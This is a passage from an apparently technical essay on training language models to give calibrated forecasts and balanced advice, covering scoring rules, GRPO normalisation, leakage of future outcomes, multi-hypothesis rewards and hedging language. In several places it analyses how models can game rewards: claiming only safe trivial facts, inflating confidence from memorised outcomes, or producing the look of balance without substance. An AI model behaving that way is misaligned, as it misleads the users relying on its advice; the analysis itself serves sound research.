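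Much of the improvement may come from the models learning to lower their forecasts. Only 27% of the training events happened, and the trained models gave low probabilities far more often than the untrained one. Under Satopää's method, which separates bias, information and noise, lower bias accounted for the largest share of the gain in both leading versions. Relative to the untrained model's score, lower bias produced an improvement of 6.1% with the logarithmic reward and 5.8% with the Brier reward, while better information produced 1.3% and 3.7%. A formula that lowered every forecast could have achieved some of this gain without reinforcement learning. Such a formula couldn't improve discrimination, which rose only modestly. Given one event that happened and one that didn't, the chance that the first had the higher forecast rose from 72% to 74% with the logarithmic reward and 75% with the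 Brier reward.

In their survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026) warn that rewarding a model only for outcomes may push it towards reciting base rates. They also cite a separate calibrator, applied after the model has answered, that outperformed forecasting-specific training. They want researchers to compare the two approaches with the same data, model and computing budget, since training may otherwise be credited with fixing a distortion that a simple correction would also fix. A drawback of correcting advice afterwards is that it can change the 60% at the end of a letter to 35%, but the letter's case for expansion will still be based on 60%.

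Training with each of the five rewards improved on the untrained model. That result is more reliable than the ranking of the rewards, because the main comparison trained only one model per reward and chance affects each training run. When Turtel and colleagues trained three models with each of the two leading rewards, the logarithmic reward came out slightly ahead even on the average Brier score, at 0.1651 against 0.1662. Individual runs ranged from 0.1635 to 0.1682, so the difference between the two rewards could easily be due to chance, but the gain of about 0.02 over the untrained model is much larger than the variation between runs.

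Outsiders would also find it hard to check the questions, because Lightning Rod Labs, where three of the five researchers work, produced them with its proprietary software. The paper doesn't say whether the test questions come from a later period than the training questions. If they don't, a training question about Indian tariffs in March could reveal the answer to a test question about Indian tariffs in February, making the trained models look better than they are.

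### Keeping the future out of the training data

Training on past events works only if the model can't find out what happened. Xu and colleagues distinguish two ways it might. The material given to the model may include information from after the forecast date, such as a news article that a search tool should have filtered out. Or the text the model was first trained on may already describe the outcome.

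In a test, either kind of leak makes a forecaster look better than it is. In training, a leak can also make the model overconfident long afterward. A model that has partly memorized how the tariff dispute ended earns the highest reward by putting 99% on that outcome, so training reinforces near-certain forecasts. The model may still give such forecasts when it advises the bicycle firm about events that haven't happened yet.

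Careful dating mostly prevents a model from learning outcomes before it forecasts them. *ALPHABET* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) started from GLM-4.5-Air, released on 28 July 2025. The training forecasts are dated from August 2025 to February 2026, so the model can't have learned the outcomes beforehand. The test covers events from March to May 2026. The model searched a stored news archive that returned only articles dated on or before the day of the forecast. The researchers also dropped cases where they found that the evidence gave away the answer.

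Even this leaves some risk, because an archive can attach the wrong date to an article. Xu and colleagues conclude that no single protocol prevents every leak. They add that accuracy often declines the further a question falls after a model's training period, so a calibration test run soon after training may overstate how well calibrated the model will be over another year of use.

Dating questions also lets the developer get more training tasks from each event. AlphaBet, a system built by Ye and colleagues, forecasts the same event on several dates before it resolves, which turned 1,028 events into 3,965 tasks. On one test set, the Brier score, measured on a scale from 0 to 2, fell from 0.731 to 0.626 with several dates per event and to 0.668 with only one. The extra dates improved the score by 0.072 for forecasts made more than two weeks ahead and by 0.017 for those made within three days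 of the end. The larger gain on early forecasts is encouraging for advice, which people usually want early. However, the extra dates also gave the model almost four times as many different situations to learn from, and the experiment can't separate the benefit of variety from the benefit of revisiting an event.

### Choosing a scoring rule

The logarithmic score is safe to use with fixed yes-or-no questions because the model can't swap a hard question for deliberate nonsense. Turtel and colleagues' results give little reason to prefer either the logarithmic or the Brier score overall. The two differ most on rare events. If a warehouse fire happens after one forecaster gave it a 5% chance and another gave it 1%, their Brier penalties are nearly equal, at 0.90 and 0.98, but their logarithmic penalties are 3.0 and 4.6. A developer whose users worry about unlikely disasters therefore has a reason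 to choose the logarithmic score.

Training code often puts a floor under the probability so that one terrible forecast doesn't outweigh all the others. Ye and colleagues show that this floor makes the score improper. If the floor is 0.1% and the true chance of a fire is 0.05%, the model gets the same penalty after a fire whether it said 0.05% or zero, but it scores slightly higher in years without a fire if it said zero. This gives the model a small incentive to call rare disasters impossible. If the model chooses its own answer as well as its confidence, as in Damani and colleagues' experiments, the bounded Brier score is safer.

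### A standard adjustment that causes overconfidence

A routine setting in the training algorithm, dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards, can do more harm than the choice between these scores. In GRPO, a widely used reinforcement learning method, the model writes a group of answers to the same prompt. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, then divides the result by the group's standard deviation, which measures how spread out the rewards are. Answers with a positive result become more likely. The division keeps the adjustments on a similar scale from one prompt to the next.

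For example, suppose an event has a true probability of 70% and a group contains two forecasts, 70% and 80%, each rewarded with the negative of its Brier score. The table shows how strongly the algorithm encourages the 80% forecast.

| | If the event happens | If it doesn't | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtracting the average only | +0.025 | −0.075 | −0.005 |
| Also dividing by the standard deviation | +1 | −1 | +0.40 |

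Without the division, the 80% forecast gains a little when the event happens and loses three times as much when it doesn't, so on average the algorithm correctly discourages it. The division makes the gain and loss the same size. Since the event happens more often than not, the algorithm then encourages the more extreme forecast.

*Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) demonstrated the effect with a logarithmic reward. In an artificial task, questions fell into 20 categories, each with its own true rate of "yes" answers. With the division, the model learned to forecast 99%, the highest probability available, for every category with a true rate above 50%, and 1%, the lowest, for every category below 50%. Without the division, its forecasts matched the true rates almost exactly. Bereket and Leskovec then trained a small language model to predict whether disrupting one gene in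 a cell would strongly affect a chosen pattern of gene activity. The calibration error was 0.29 with the division and 0.04 without it. Accuracy, the share of predictions on the right side of 50%, was almost the same (67% with the division and 68% without), so a developer who tracked only accuracy would have missed the problem.

Ye and colleagues extend the analysis to questions with more than two possible outcomes. For large groups, and leaving out a small constant, the division pulls the model towards

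$$\tilde q_k \propto \frac{q_k}{\sigma_k},$$

where *q*ₖ is the best estimate of the probability of outcome *k*, and *σ*ₖ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards when *k* happens. Suppose a yes-or-no event has a true probability of 80% and the model's forecasts cluster closely around that figure. The rewards are then about four times as spread out when the event fails to happen as when it happens. Odds of 4 to 1 become odds of 16 to 1, so the algorithm pulls a well-calibrated model from 80% towards 94%, and the pull gets stronger as the forecasts rise. With several outcomes the division can also flatten the probabilities or shift them between outcomes, but in the AlphaBet experiments it made them too extreme.

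In those experiments, the Brier score (from 0 to 2) was 0.763 with the division and 0.673 without it. About half of that gap seems to come from unusable answers, which each received the worst possible score. The model trained with the division gave 121 of them out of 3,188, compared with 3 for the other model. The second pair of models, trained with the logarithmic reward, makes a cleaner comparison because both gave few unusable answers. They scored 0.779 with the division and 0.687 without it, nearly the same gap. The models in each pair did not differ significantly in how often the outcome they rated most likely was the right one.

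To fix this, the developer only has to leave out the division by the group's standard deviation. Damani and colleagues and Turtel and colleagues both did so. Bereket and Leskovec also got well-calibrated models from PPO and RLOO, two other common algorithms that don't use this division.

### Does calibration carry over to open advice?

Calibration training carries over to some new questions. Training with the combined reward roughly halved the model's calibration error on tasks it had never trained on, and Ye and colleagues also found signs that the effect is general. They gave the same news articles to GLM-4.5-Air before and after training, and the trained version's Brier score was about 0.06 better. With no articles, the untrained model scored 0.801 and the trained model scored 0.765. Giving every outcome the same probability would have scored 0.771. Training seems to have taught the model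 to be less confident when it has no evidence.

Other results are less encouraging. Ye and colleagues retrained the same model with OpenForecaster, an earlier method that rewards correct answers and accurate confidence, using 52,183 questions generated from news articles. The model's Brier score improved from 0.612 to 0.583 on one set of forecasting questions but worsened from 0.731 to 0.765 on another. OpenForecaster gives one answer with one confidence, so on the second set the researchers had to spread the remaining probability evenly over the other outcomes, which may have hurt the score. Both changes are also small compared with the uncertainty in the scores. Still, if a gain on one set of forecasting questions can vanish on another, it may not carry over to advice, which differs more from the training task.

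All these tests used questions with checkable answers. When a model gives advice, it chooses which claims to make, and the combined reward would be higher for safe ones. "Sales will depend on the price" is right at least 99% of the time and would earn an average reward of about 0.98. "A trial in two cities will sell 200 bicycles in six months" might have a 60% chance of being right and would earn an average of 0.36, but it is the only one of the two claims the firm can use. A developer who wants to reward calibration in advice therefore has to choose the events beforehand and require a probability for each.

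What a model learns from news questions may also be wrong for questions about the firm. If it has learned that most proposed events don't happen, it might lower the probability it gives to a profit in one conversation and to a loss in another. The proposed test would expose this by reversing the question, because the two probabilities would add up to less than 100%.

A good probability doesn't guarantee good reasoning. Turtel and colleagues scored only the final number, so a one-sided argument that ended in 35% would get the same score as Ben's. When an unlikely venture succeeds, an answer like Anna's gets the best score in its group, and the algorithm makes its whole argument more likely. Over thousands of questions such answers lose more than they gain, so training corrects the overconfident number, but it corrects the argument only if the argument helped to produce that number.

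A model that states a calibrated probability may not have reached it by weighing several views. Xu and colleagues cite a study of open-weight models that found many forecasts were largely settled before the model had written any of its reasoning. When that happens, training could correct the probability but leave the argument as one-sided as before, unless the reward also covers the hypotheses the model considers.

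A developer could directly measure how well calibration carries over from forecasting questions to advice. The model would first answer questions with set resolution dates in the usual forecasting format. Then, in fresh conversations, it would advise a firm, a ministry or a charity on a decision that depends on the same events, and state a probability for each event. The developer could score both sets of probabilities once the outcomes are known. None of the training experiments described here included this comparison.

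## Training models to weigh several hypotheses

Suppose the bicycle firm runs its trial in two American cities and sells 90 bicycles in six months instead of the 200 it hoped for. On the evidence so far, there is a 50% chance that the main reason is the high price, a 30% chance that it is the lack of anyone to repair the bicycles, and a 20% chance that it is launching at the wrong time of year. A model trained only to state one calibrated probability could argue at length that the price is to blame, put 50% at the end and get the best reward available. The firm still wouldn't know whether to spend its remaining money on a price cut or on repair shops.

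A developer who wants the model to weigh all three explanations can ask for them in the prompt, fine-tune the model on examples that reconcile them, or reward the probabilities it gives to each. The yardstick for all of these methods is the multi-option Brier score, the version that runs from 0 to 2:

$$\sum_k (q_k-o_k)^2,$$

where *q*ₖ is the stated probability of explanation *k*, and *o*ₖ is 1 for the explanation that turns out to be right and 0 for the others.

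| Stated chances | If price is the reason | If repairs | If timing | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 30%, 20% | 0.38 | 0.78 | 0.98 | 0.62 |
| A third each | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| 90%, 5%, 5% | 0.015 | 1.715 | 1.715 | 0.865 |

The honest answer has the best expected score. The confident answer does worse than giving every explanation the same probability, which scores 1 − 1/*K* for *K* explanations (*Forecast-Dojo*, 2026).

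### Asking for rival explanations before the verdict

A prompt can have the model list the explanations that fit the facts, say what each one predicts, look for evidence that separates them, and then give each a probability before recommending anything. Okumura's follow-up question showed that models can often produce objections they had left out, so a prompt may be enough to bring these out, though that doesn't necessarily improve the forecast.

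*Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025) compared many prompts with a plain control prompt. The table shows some of the results. Negative changes are improvements, and the p-values are adjusted for the number of prompts tested.

| Prompt | Change in Brier score | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency-based reasoning | −0.019 | 0.022 |
| Base rate first | −0.016 | 0.036 |
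| Pros and cons | −0.014 | 0.086 |
| Premortem (imagine that the forecast failed and explain why) | −0.013 | 0.089 |
| Paraphrase the question | −0.013 | 0.146 |
| Hypothetical scenarios | −0.012 | 0.113 |

The effect of prompts about past frequencies is significant at the usual 0.05 threshold and the effect of prompts about opposing views isn't, but each change has a standard error of about 0.006, so the differences are too small to rank the prompts. Rewording the question was associated with about the same gain as listing pros and cons, even though it adds no rival view. Some of the benefit may therefore come simply from writing more before answering.

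Asking for a probability for every possible answer seems to help more. Wang, Ma and Liu (2025), in *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt*, compared three prompts on trivia questions and clinical cases with no fixed list of answers. They asked models for an answer with a confidence, two guesses with a confidence in each, or all the plausible answers plus "none of the above", with probabilities adding up to 100%. The table shows Brier scores for each model's final answer, on the scale from 0 to 1.

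| Model | One answer | Two guesses | Full distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.609 | 0.539 | 0.333 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.512 | 0.468 | 0.304 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.301 | 0.284 | 0.215 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.288 | 0.240 | 0.210 |

The share of right answers hardly changed, so the prompt mostly corrected overconfidence. The results are less impressive compared with stating the same confidence for every answer, equal to the model's overall accuracy. GPT-4.1 was right about 67% of the time, so this method would have scored about 0.22. The smallest model was right 32% of the time, so it would also have scored about 0.22, far better than its actual 0.333. These are older models, and the larger ones gained less from the prompt, so current models may gain less still.

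When Wang and colleagues removed the "None of the above" option, the smallest model's score worsened from 0.333 to 0.476, presumably because the model had to divide 100% probability among answers that might all be wrong. For the bicycle firm, the equivalent is a line for "some other reason".

The prompt can also lower accuracy on problems that don't naturally invite alternatives. On olympiad mathematics problems, asking for a distribution lowered Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 73.4% to 67.0%, though reinforcement learning restored it. A developer might therefore ask for several explanations of a firm's weak sales but only one answer to its break-even calculation.

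*Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) found a similar pattern in reasoning models. Asking for several answers lowered calibration error for the GPT, DeepSeek and Gemini models tested, while accuracy stayed about the same. Specialised prompts had small effects overall.

Making a model more doubtful helps only if it is overconfident. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) asked models how likely scientific hypotheses were to be supported, given some evidence. GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Opus 5 ranked a supported hypothesis above an unsupported one about three quarters of the time. But models tended to give probabilities that were too low, and these two did not score significantly better than a forecaster who always states the base rate. Telling models to start from 50%, the true base rate, modestly improved calibration but made them worse at telling supported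 hypotheses from unsupported ones. Prompting them to think harder about why a hypothesis might fail could have pushed their probabilities even lower.

### Fine-tuning on examples that reconcile the explanations

For fine-tuning, the developer collects cases and has experts or a stronger model write good answers to them. The model then learns to predict those answers word by word. A good answer for the bicycle firm would use both explanations to decide what to do, rather than just give each one a paragraph. It might say that a price cut will show whether price is the problem, but will lose money on every sale if the real problem is repairs. It might therefore recommend that the firm cut the price in one city and sign up a repair shop in the other.

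With this method, a model can learn phrases that express doubt without learning when to use them. *SAGE* (2026) illustrates this with two multiple-choice questions. A model would answer A almost every time to the first, but its answers to the second would vary widely. If the training example for each question contains answer A, the answer doesn't show that the stated uncertainty should be low for the first and high for the second.

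Sampling a model many times measures only how consistently it gives each explanation. If 90 of 100 answers name the price as the cause, the chance that they are right could still be 50%.

Damani and colleagues tried a small amount of fine-tuning before reinforcement learning on mathematics. They took 500 solutions from the untrained model, had DeepSeek-R1 analyze the doubtful steps in each, and trained the model on the result. On unfamiliar subjects, this lowered the calibration error to 0.18, from 0.25 with reinforcement learning alone, but accuracy fell from 50.9% to 43.8%.

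Most of that loss occurred because the model often found the right answer in its reasoning but then put an unrelated number in the answer field, a habit it seems to have picked up from the mathematics problems. Adding an instruction not to do this raised accuracy to 49.8%, with a calibration error of 0.21, so fine-tuning still helped a little. But fine-tuning can also teach a model formatting habits unrelated to what it is meant to learn.

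Choosing training examples by their results can also make a model overconfident. Suppose a developer has several answers to each past case and keeps the one with the best Brier score. Whenever the price was the reason, an answer that gave price a 90% probability beats one that gave it 50%, by 0.015 to 0.38. The training set fills with confident answers that happened to be right, and the model learns that confident answers are always right. It is safer to choose a way of writing answers by its average score over many cases, and then keep all the answers it produced, including those that turned out badly.

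### Rewarding a distribution over hypotheses

With reinforcement learning, the model writes its own explanations and probabilities, and the developer scores them against what turned out to be true. The scoring rule affects what the model learns. Wang and colleagues rewarded only the top answer and its confidence, apart from a fixed penalty when the probabilities didn't add up to 100%. Under that rule, 50%, 45% and 5% would earn the same reward in the bicycle case as 50%, 30% and 20%. The multi-option Brier score is 0.665 for the first set and 0.62 for the second. The difference matters to a firm deciding whether to test the third explanation.

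Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, extended the combined reward for correctness and calibration to several answers. The model writes *K* different answers, each with a confidence, and the reward is

$$R=\sum_{i=1}^{K} c_i-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}(q_i-c_i)^2,$$

where *c*ᵢ is 1 if answer *i* is right. In the bicycle case, a model that lists all three explanations with honest probabilities averages 1 − 0.62/3, or 0.79. If it replaces the timing explanation with a useless one and gives that 0%, it averages 0.65. The model therefore gains by finding the less likely explanation as well as by weighting it correctly.

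The clearest test used medical cases in which several diagnoses could fit the symptoms. Puri and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 25,000 of these cases, with and without the calibration term. They compared models trained to give three diagnoses with models trained to give one. The last column shows the accuracy of one randomly picked answer for single answers, and of the first diagnosis for lists.

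| Reward used in training | Trained to give | Asked for | Correct diagnoses per set of three | Accuracy of one answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | one | one, three times over | 0.62 | 50% |
| Correctness | one | a list of three | 0.67 | 42% |
| Correctness | three | a list of three | 0.79 | 42% |
| Combined | one | one, three times over | 0.65 | 55% |
| Combined | one | a list of three | 0.49 | 32% |
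| Combined | three | a list of three | 0.77 | 43% |

A model trained to give lists found more of the correct diagnoses than a single-answer model prompted for a list. It also used fewer words than three separate answers, which repeated much of the same reasoning. However, its first choice was less reliable than a single answer. With the correctness reward, just asking for a list lowered the accuracy of the first answer from 50% to 42%, and training on lists did not restore it. That reward doesn't depend on the order of the answers, so it gives the model no incentive to put the best one first.

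Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on what the user can do next. If the bicycle firm can test two remedies cheaply, a list that contains the true reason is more useful than a slightly better first guess. The first guess matters more if the firm has money for only one remedy.

The method did worse on the HotpotQA questions with missing information. The model's three answers included the right one less than 30% of the time, but its confidences tended to add up to about 100%. The rules allowed a lower total, but the model did not learn to give one. The calibration error for the top answer was 0.31, compared with 0.13 for the model trained to give one answer. An explicit "none of the above" option might have helped, as it did in the prompting experiment.

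When a question lists the possible outcomes, rewarding a model for its whole distribution can also make its top choice more accurate. In the AlphaBet experiments, the outcome that the model rated most likely was right 41.6% of the time before training and 50.5% after. Ye and colleagues also tested whether training had improved the model's research by giving the articles it found to other models. GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both forecast slightly better from the trained model's articles than from the untrained model's, by 0.011 and 0.012 on the scale from 0 to 2. When the trained and untrained versions read the same articles, the trained version did better by about 0.06. Most of the improvement therefore came from turning evidence into probabilities, and only a little from finding better evidence.

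Such gains may not carry over to new subjects. In the study of scientific hypotheses, training with proper scoring rules improved both calibration and discrimination. In a field left out of training, the model still gave a sensible range of probabilities, but it lacked the knowledge to distinguish better hypotheses from worse ones. Similarly, a model trained on medical or news questions might give a sensible range of probabilities to the possible reasons for weak bicycle sales but be unable to identify the most likely one.

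These results favour using the methods in order of how much training they need. Prompting for a full distribution needs none, so it is the baseline. A few hundred examples can teach the model the form of an answer. Calibrating its probabilities requires a reward based on outcomes, because the model can't learn how often it is wrong from a prompt or an example.

### The danger of rewarding the look of balance

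A developer who has no outcomes to score answers against might instead reward good practice, such as considering other perspectives and citing comparison classes. The tournament organisers similarly judged some forecasters on whether they followed the training guidelines, which is called process accountability. Karvetski and colleagues estimated its effects alongside those of training and teamwork, with accuracy measured in standard deviations.

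| Condition | Extra words per explanation | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Judged on following guidelines | 20.6 | 0.04 |
| Training | 15.9 | 0.09 |
| Teamwork | 8.5 | 0.18 |

Judging people on the guidelines added the most words and the least accuracy. With length held constant, it raised dialectical complexity, the weighing of opposing views, by only 0.02 points on the seven-point scale.

The averages for the fourth year suggest that the benefit may be even smaller. Trained people working alone scored 0.01 without this grading, 0.00 when judged on the guidelines alone, and 0.09 when judged on both the guidelines and their accuracy. Trained teams scored 0.21, 0.18 and 0.22, in the same order. Each group of people working alone had only about 80 or 90 members, so the 0.09 could be luck. Still, these results don't support grading the process instead of the outcome, and a developer who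 wants to reward good practice should at least reward accuracy as well.

Language models can also express doubt about the wrong part of a problem. Damani and colleagues give an example in which a model had to work out how many different films five friends had seen. The model failed to subtract some films that smaller groups had watched together, and answered 71 instead of 63. In its analysis, it then carefully weighed two readings of a phrase in the question and settled on 60% confidence. A grader looking for rival interpretations would have found them, even though they had nothing to do with the error.

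In an example from Puri and colleagues, the model's output ranks pneumonia above bronchitis and describes bronchitis as less likely, but gives both a probability of 30%.

Researchers can test whether an analysis is useful by removing the stated confidence and checking whether a second model can use the rest to predict if the answer is right. When Damani's group did this, small classifiers predicted better from answers with an analysis of uncertainty than from answers without one, so the analysis contained some information about correctness. A larger classifier did about equally well with either, perhaps because it could spot the weak points in the solution by itself. A developer could run the same test on advice and stop rewarding any kind of paragraph that doesn't help a reader predict which advice will fail.

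### Too many scenarios

Asking for more explanations can lead a forecaster to overrate each one, as the foxes did in Tetlock's scenario exercises. In its first year, the Good Judgment Project, the tournament group led by Mellers and Tetlock, randomly assigned 2,400 forecasters to probability training, scenario training or no training, and to different ways of working. After seeing both kinds of training at work, the organisers kept probability training and dropped scenario training in the second year, though that doesn't prove that scenario training did harm.

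The probabilities of the branches must add up to the probability of the whole, so the error that Tetlock found can be caught by adding them up. Suppose that before the trial the model gives a 40% chance of selling fewer than 200 bicycles. It then considers what the main reason might be, and gives 25% to a high price, 15% to repairs, 15% to bad timing, 10% to a new tariff and 10% to a rival's discount. These add up to 75%, nearly twice the chance it gave to the shortfall.

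To apply the check, the developer has the model first estimate the probability of the overall outcome, preferably from a class of comparable cases. The model then divides that probability among possible reasons, including a category for anything not listed. Each category covers cases where that reason is the *main* one, so the categories don't overlap. For example, if the chance of a shortfall is 40% and the model splits it 50%, 30% and 20%, the categories get probabilities of 20%, 12% and 8%.

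If the total is wrong, software can rescale the numbers, but having the model think again sometimes works better. In experiments by Wang and colleagues on questions without a fixed list of answers, rescaling improved the smallest model's Brier score from 0.333 to 0.306 but worsened GPT-4.1's from 0.210 to 0.223. For both models, it made the confidences less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones. Rescaling also assumes that the estimate for the whole was right. Sometimes the list includes a real danger that was left out of the first estimate, and the estimate for the whole should go up.

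The best number of explanations depends on the aim. When Puri and colleagues raised the number of diagnoses from two to five, the number of correct ones in each set rose steadily. Wang's group found that asking for more than two guesses did not substantially improve the stated confidences. A model could therefore generate many explanations at first, then give separate probabilities only to the few that would change the advice and group the rest under "some other reason".

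### Questions that never resolve

All these rewards depend on learning which explanation was right, and for many open questions nobody ever finds out. A developer can still grade the advice by using a judge, by using related questions whose answers do become known, or by checking whether the model's answers are consistent with one another.

A judge, human or machine, can grade any answer immediately. Several of the experiments above used a language model as a judge, but it was given the correct answer and only had to decide whether the response matched. Without a correct answer, the judge has to assess the reasoning, which again risks rewarding answers that only look balanced. The developer can reduce this risk by asking the judge a narrower question, such as whether the recommendation would change if repairs rather than price were the main reason, and having people check a sample of its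 verdicts.

An open question's resolvable sub-questions do have real outcomes, and they needn't be yes-or-no questions. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025), the paper behind OpenForecaster, trained models on questions such as which company the US government would buy more than 5% of by September 2025. The models had to think of the candidates themselves, much as an adviser has to think of explanations.

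For the bicycle firm, a good sub-question is one on which the explanations disagree. Suppose the firm cuts the price in one city, and the question is whether sales there will rise by a quarter within three months. The chance might be 80% if price is the main problem, 20% if repairs are, and 30% if timing is. With the honest split, the forecast should be

$$0.5\times0.8+0.3\times0.2+0.2\times0.3=0.52.$$

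But one sub-question isn't enough, because a model that put 44% on price, 0% on repairs and 56% on timing would also forecast 52% and get the same score. A question about the other city, where the firm signs up a repair shop, distinguishes the two splits. If a rise in sales there has a 20% chance under the price explanation, 80% under repairs and 30% under timing, the honest split gives a forecast of 40% and the other about 26%.

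Even good sub-questions let a developer grade only forecasts, and Xu and colleagues warn that rewarding a single outcome can encourage a model to rationalise it. The developer therefore needs hundreds of firms, ministries and charities, each with its own sub-questions.

The developer can run consistency checks without knowing the outcome. These test whether the branches add up to the whole, whether the answer stays consistent when the question is reversed, and whether the forecast for the price cut equals the 52% implied by the model's own explanations. The last check is especially useful because it catches a model that lists rival explanations but doesn't use them in its forecast.

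But a consistent model can still be wrong. A model that gives every explanation a probability of one third would pass the consistency check, and so would one that always gives its top explanation 90%. In the price-cut example, the second model would forecast about 75%, which follows correctly from its probabilities for the explanations. We can only tell that 52% was the better forecast by comparing forecasts with sales figures over many such cases. A sensible reward would therefore weight the sub-questions most heavily and subtract a penalty for inconsistency. The judge could check only that the sub-questions bear on the decision.

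## When hedging informs and when it says nothing

The bicycle firm reads a model's advice as sentences, and good probabilities can get lost in the wording. After the disappointing trial in two cities, a model might write:

"A price reduction may be worth considering, although other factors could also be affecting sales and results may vary."

This sentence fits any outcome and would suit a firm that sells pianos equally well. A hedge tells the reader something only if the adviser would have worded it differently in a different case. Here is a more informative version:

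"Cut the price in Chicago for three months. There is about a 52% chance that sales there will rise by a quarter. If they don't, stop discounting and pay for a repair shop instead."

The second version is no more confident, since 52% is close to even odds. But it gives a probability the firm can check and states which result would change the advice. That condition follows from the model's own explanations, because by Bayes' rule a failed price cut would lower the chance that price is the main problem from 50% to 21% and raise the chance for repairs from 30% to 50%.

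A hedge can be informative without giving a probability or picking one option. A firm can act on "Enter the market only if a retailer orders 100 bicycles," which gives no probability. A trial in two cities is more informative than the vague hybrid strategies that Romasanta and colleagues warn against, because it rules out more options.

### A calibrated forecast can be useless

A precise number can be as uninformative as "results may vary". In the test that Turtel and colleagues gave their trained forecasters, 28.5% of the events happened. Someone who answered 28.5% to every question would have been perfectly calibrated, but their Brier score of 0.204 would have been worse than that of any of the trained models.

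The constant answer scores worse because it doesn't show which events are more likely than others. Someone who relies on it and acts only on events with at least an even chance would never act, and would miss all of the roughly 275 events that happened. Hearing "28.5%" once may correct a belief that most such events happen, but hearing it again about the next case adds no information.

Correcting a model's overconfidence can reduce its calibration error without helping it distinguish right answers from wrong ones. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) studied a puzzle in which GPT-4.1 had to place the piece that a person described. It chose the right piece 53% of the time, but gave its choices an average probability of 97%. A standard correction that makes all the probabilities less extreme cut the calibration error from 0.44 to 0.16.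 However, a right choice had a higher probability than a wrong one 62% of the time after the correction, compared with 64% before it. The corrected Brier score was 0.271, still worse than the 0.249 the model would have scored by giving every choice a probability of 53%.

### Do accurate forecasters hedge more?

The evidence on human forecasters is mixed. Karvetski and colleagues reported two correlations between tentative words and accuracy, 0.17 and 0.03. Only the first was significant, and it was not significantly higher than the 0.12 correlation between word count and accuracy.

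Probability training was associated with a drop of 0.41 points in tentative words, from about 5.5 on a 100-point scale. Teamwork improved accuracy more than training did, but was associated with slightly more tentative words. A developer therefore can't assume that adding or removing "perhaps" will improve a model's forecasts.

In *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text*, Zong, Ritter and Hovy (2020) found a clearer link. They compared the 500 most accurate and 500 least accurate forecasters on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting website, and the accurate group expressed more uncertainty. The researchers also trained a classifier that identified a person's group correctly about 70% of the time. The phrases most predictive of an accurate forecaster included "it seems unlikely" and "it is likely", which are cautious but still indicate which outcome is more likely. They also included "there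 is no" and "they won't", which aren't cautious. "It will be" and "will continue to" were predictive of an inaccurate forecaster.

Perhaps skilled forecasters hedge when the evidence is weak and write plainly when it is strong. A list of phrases can't confirm this, because it doesn't show what the forecasters were writing about.

### What a model means by "very likely"

Language models interpret uncertainty words roughly as people do. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models to turn 11 expressions into numbers from 0 to 100 and compared the answers with averages from 20 human studies. On average the models put the expressions in the same order as people did. The largest gap was for "possible", which averaged about 51 for models and 37 for people.

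The human average for "possible" also hides disagreement, because some people take the word to mean a chance near zero and others a chance near 50%. If a model tells the bicycle firm's board that a profit is "possible", one director may think there is almost no chance of a profit while another thinks there is about an even chance.

A model may interpret an uncertainty phrase as people do and still use it differently. In *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) had models answer questions using uncertainty phrases, then calculated which value for each phrase best predicted whether the answers were right. The table shows some results for GPT-4o, an older model, on science questions.

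| Phrase | Value to human readers | Value fitted to GPT-4o's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Absolutely certain | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| I think | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| Almost certain | 0.92 | 0.68 |
| Very likely | 0.85 | 0.36 |
| Likely | 0.66 | 0.00 |

The fitted values run from exactly 0 to exactly 1, which suggests that the researchers rescaled them, so they probably aren't literal success rates. Their order is more informative, and it conflicts with what people usually mean by these phrases, since answers with "I think" were better than answers with "almost certain". On a set of school mathematics problems, a reader who gave GPT-4o's phrases their usual meanings would have ranked a right answer above a wrong one only 41% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Using the fitted values raised this to about 60%.

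A developer could give users a dictionary of what each hedging phrase means when a particular model writes it, but the meanings change from task to task. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (Liu and Cohan, 2026) studied 13 models on 11 datasets and estimated a model's confidence in a statement by how rarely the model's other answers to the same question contradicted it. For GPT-5, a dictionary made from one dataset was off by an average of 11 points on new questions from that dataset and 26 points on other datasets.

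Most models ranked the phrases in a similar order across datasets, but much of this consistency came from the difference between hedged and unhedged sentences. When Liu and Cohan left out unhedged sentences, the correlation between rankings fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B.

Having a second model put accurate probabilities into words isn't reliable either. In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) gave nine models, including GPT-5.4, simulated predictions. The models chose from seven phrases for how likely the event was and seven for how uncertain the prediction was. They usually made the same choices when given the same input, but they sometimes used a stronger phrase for a lower probability. Supplying the key figures directly didn't solve the problem.

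The models did worse at describing uncertainty, though that part of the test may have been unfair. Even the least certain predictions had a standard deviation of only about 7 percentage points. "Completely uncertain" would be the wrong description for any of them, yet the scoring penalised models for leaving phrases unused.

The simplest way to clarify a hedge is to put a number beside the word, as in "likely (about 65%)". The reader then doesn't have to guess what the model means by "likely", although the 65% still has to be accurate.

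### How people act on a hedge

Poelitz and colleagues also tested whether hedges help people catch a model's mistakes. They showed 210 people recordings of the puzzle task and asked whether they would accept the AI's latest move. In the conditions shown here, participants couldn't see the board, and only 36% of the moves were right. The last column is a rough calculation from the reported figures. It counts a decision as good if the participant accepted a right move or rejected a wrong one.

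| Message | Accepted right moves | Accepted wrong moves | Good decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 79% | 78% | 43% |
| With an exact description of the piece | 79% | 57% | 56% |
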